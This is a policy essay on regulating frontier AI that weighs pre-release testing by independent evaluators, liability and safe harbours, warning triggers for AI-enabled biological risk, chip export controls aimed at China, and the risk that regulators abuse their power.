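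One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). The executive order described participation as voluntary, but companies had just learned what the government could do to them if they displeased it.

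### Testing before release

Amodei wants AI regulation to resemble aviation safety. Independent experts would have to test the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse a release if a model posed an unacceptable risk. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Until recently Amodei favoured transparency rules, because nobody knew enough about the risks to write good safety standards. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

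A more detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published in the same month would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Chemical weapons aren't on the list, although SB 53 covers them. The omission is defensible if the aim is to prevent the largest disasters, but a federal law that copied the list and overrode state laws could leave chemical risks with less oversight than they have now.

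An independent evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk reports, examine its most capable models and publish an opinion. The framework gives four grounds on which an agency could act:

1. The company hasn't completed or published the required reports.
2. The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
4. The company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

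The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse of these powers, the agency might have to go to court and might be limited to these four grounds rather than its own assessment of risk.

Under that limit, Amazon's phone calls would not have been enough to remove Fable. But the agency also could not act if its own scientists discovered a danger that both the company and the evaluator had missed. A better rule would let the agency suspend a model briefly on its own evidence, with the suspension ending unless a court upheld it. Anthropic suggests similar temporary powers for imminent catastrophes.

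Aviation is an encouraging comparison because flying became very safe without becoming rare. But aircraft regulators have learned from decades of crashes, and they know how to test a wing much better than anyone knows how to test a model for biological uplift. Aviation also provides a warning, since the American regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

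AI evaluators could similarly become too friendly with developers, since a developer that picks its own evaluator will be tempted to pick a lenient one. Anthropic proposes that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, with a common fund paying them. These details matter at least as much as the power to block, because the agency would rely heavily on the evaluators' findings under the framework.

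### Liability

A government can hold developers liable for harm their models contribute to, instead of approving models in advance. The Senate draft would impose a duty of care, which generally means a legal duty to take reasonable precautions. Liability lets developers choose their own safeguards, and they usually know more about their models than a regulator does.

The threat of a lawsuit may be too weak to make developers guard against a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that causes $10 trillion in damage, and that its developer has assets of $500 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million. It has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that would eliminate the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth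 the money to society.

Victims would also have to show that the model made a difference. The attacker may have used several models, and a developer can argue that the information was available elsewhere. Records of what users asked would help settle this, but a developer of open-weight models usually has none. Courts are reluctant to hold a company liable for someone else's crime unless the company should have foreseen it.

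A safe harbour protects a company from some legal claims if it follows certain rules. It could persuade developers to accept outside testing, and without it small companies might be unable to risk releasing anything. But tests and models change quickly, so a company could meet last year's standard while knowing its new model was dangerous. In its framework, Anthropic opposes giving developers immunity, or even a presumption in their favour, for complying with federal rules.

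Anthropic does want a narrower safe harbour for companies that share information about threats with each other and with the government. This is much easier to justify. If a company bans someone who seems to be working on a weapon, the public is safer if it can warn its competitors without fear of a lawsuit.

### Deciding in advance what counts as an alarm

Panjabi wants governments to agree on specific warning signs and how to respond to each. He learned the value of this in 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi advised him to wait, because officials had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained transmission between people, which the data didn't show.

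He proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each with its own policy response. The first is evidence that someone without advanced expertise used AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement, and the response is independent testing of models before release. The second is an order to a DNA supplier for a worrying AI-generated sequence, or the use of such a sequence in an automated laboratory, and the response is ways to trace the output of biological design tools. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, and the response is wider screening by suppliers and laboratories.

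The triggers in Panjabi's plan are useful because they are based on what people can do rather than what a chatbot will answer, but most of the actions paired with them need to be in place beforehand. Without independent tests, nobody may notice the first trigger, and without tracing, nobody may recognise that AI generated a suspicious sequence. The plan also leaves open what should happen to the model. For example, a government could add that if an independent trial confirms the first trigger, the developer must limit the model's biology abilities to trusted users until its safeguards pass a new test.

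Officials also have to agree on what evidence is enough to show that a trigger has been met. Anthropic's September judgement that Mythos 5.1 could help people with basic training make a known weapon sounds close to Panjabi's first trigger, but no laboratory trial supported the judgement. A government that had adopted the trigger would have had to decide whether the judgement was enough evidence.

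### Chips and China

An American law can't directly stop a developer in China from releasing a model, but the American government can limit that developer's access to computing power. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips for years, and Chinese companies have got around this by renting the chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it entirely lost access to chips abroad.

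Restricting exports of AI chips to China could delay the spread of dangerous AI capabilities and give people more time to build defences. But export controls don't affect models that people have already downloaded, and China makes its own AI chips, though fewer and less efficient ones. The controls also slow cancer research in China as much as dangerous work. And developers with less computing power may have less available for safety tests.

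China has also regulated companies that offer generative AI to its public since August 2023. Many of them have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules are mainly about illegal or politically unacceptable content. They cover only models offered to the public in China, so they do little about foreigners who download Chinese weights. A Chinese safety framework revised in September 2025 warns about AI spreading knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance rather than law.

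Talks on AI between the United States and China have been uneven. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the autumn of 2026 President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two countries appear to have published no agreement on biological misuse of AI.

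Governments share an interest in keeping biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists, and have acted on it before. In 2004 the UN Security Council, including America, China and Russia, unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws that stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution predates modern AI, but governments could build on this commitment without giving up any military programme.

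Although the United States and China share an interest in preventing misuse, a limit on releasing weights would hurt Chinese companies more. They publish most of the leading open-weight models, while their American competitors mostly sell access to closed ones. The two governments may also be unwilling to exchange detailed biology tests, since each could suspect the other of wanting them for its own weapons work. They could start with less sensitive steps, with each government testing its own companies' models before release, telling the other which thresholds it uses and warning it about serious incidents.

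### Would such rules do more harm than good?

The most capable models come from a few large companies with offices, customers and bank accounts, so governments can fine these companies or keep them out of a market. Regulators can also put pressure on cloud companies that host a foreign model. A common objection is that the rules are unenforceable, because no regulator can control what everyone does with a downloaded model and a small foreign developer may ignore American law. Even with these gaps, an enforceable law can delay the spread of an ability, though it probably can't prevent it.

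Executive Order 14409 itself makes the usual objection that burdensome rules would stifle the innovation that keeps America ahead. The harm to competitiveness depends heavily on how long tests take and which companies have to take them. Suppose the leading company is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival and a test takes 30 days. Its lead falls to 60 days if only it has to take the test, but stays at 90 if both companies do. Foreign rivals outside the law would still gain 30 days, which is a real drawback, but American companies usually lead Chinese ones by more than that. An unpredictable ban like the one on Fable could do more damage than a test with a known deadline.

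A government that can block a model can use that power to punish its developer. An administration could approve a friendly company's model quickly and keep finding problems with a critic's. This worry isn't far-fetched, since Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Trump administration over how the government could use its models when the order against Fable came. Published standards, equal treatment of equally capable models and quick access to a court would make abuse harder but not impossible, particularly if the evidence were secret. Leaving out the power to block wouldn't remove the danger either, because the administration used existing export controls in June.

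Finally, companies that ask for regulation may hope to gain from it, since a large developer can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. The revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's framework partly address this concern by exempting small companies. Anthropic's opposition to immunity from lawsuits also goes against its financial interest. But mandatory testing would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, who compete with Anthropic and can't rely on classifiers or account bans to pass. The difference in risk is real, even though a rule based on it would burden Anthropic's rivals. A fair law would let these developers pass in another way, for example by showing that their filtering of the training data withstands retraining.
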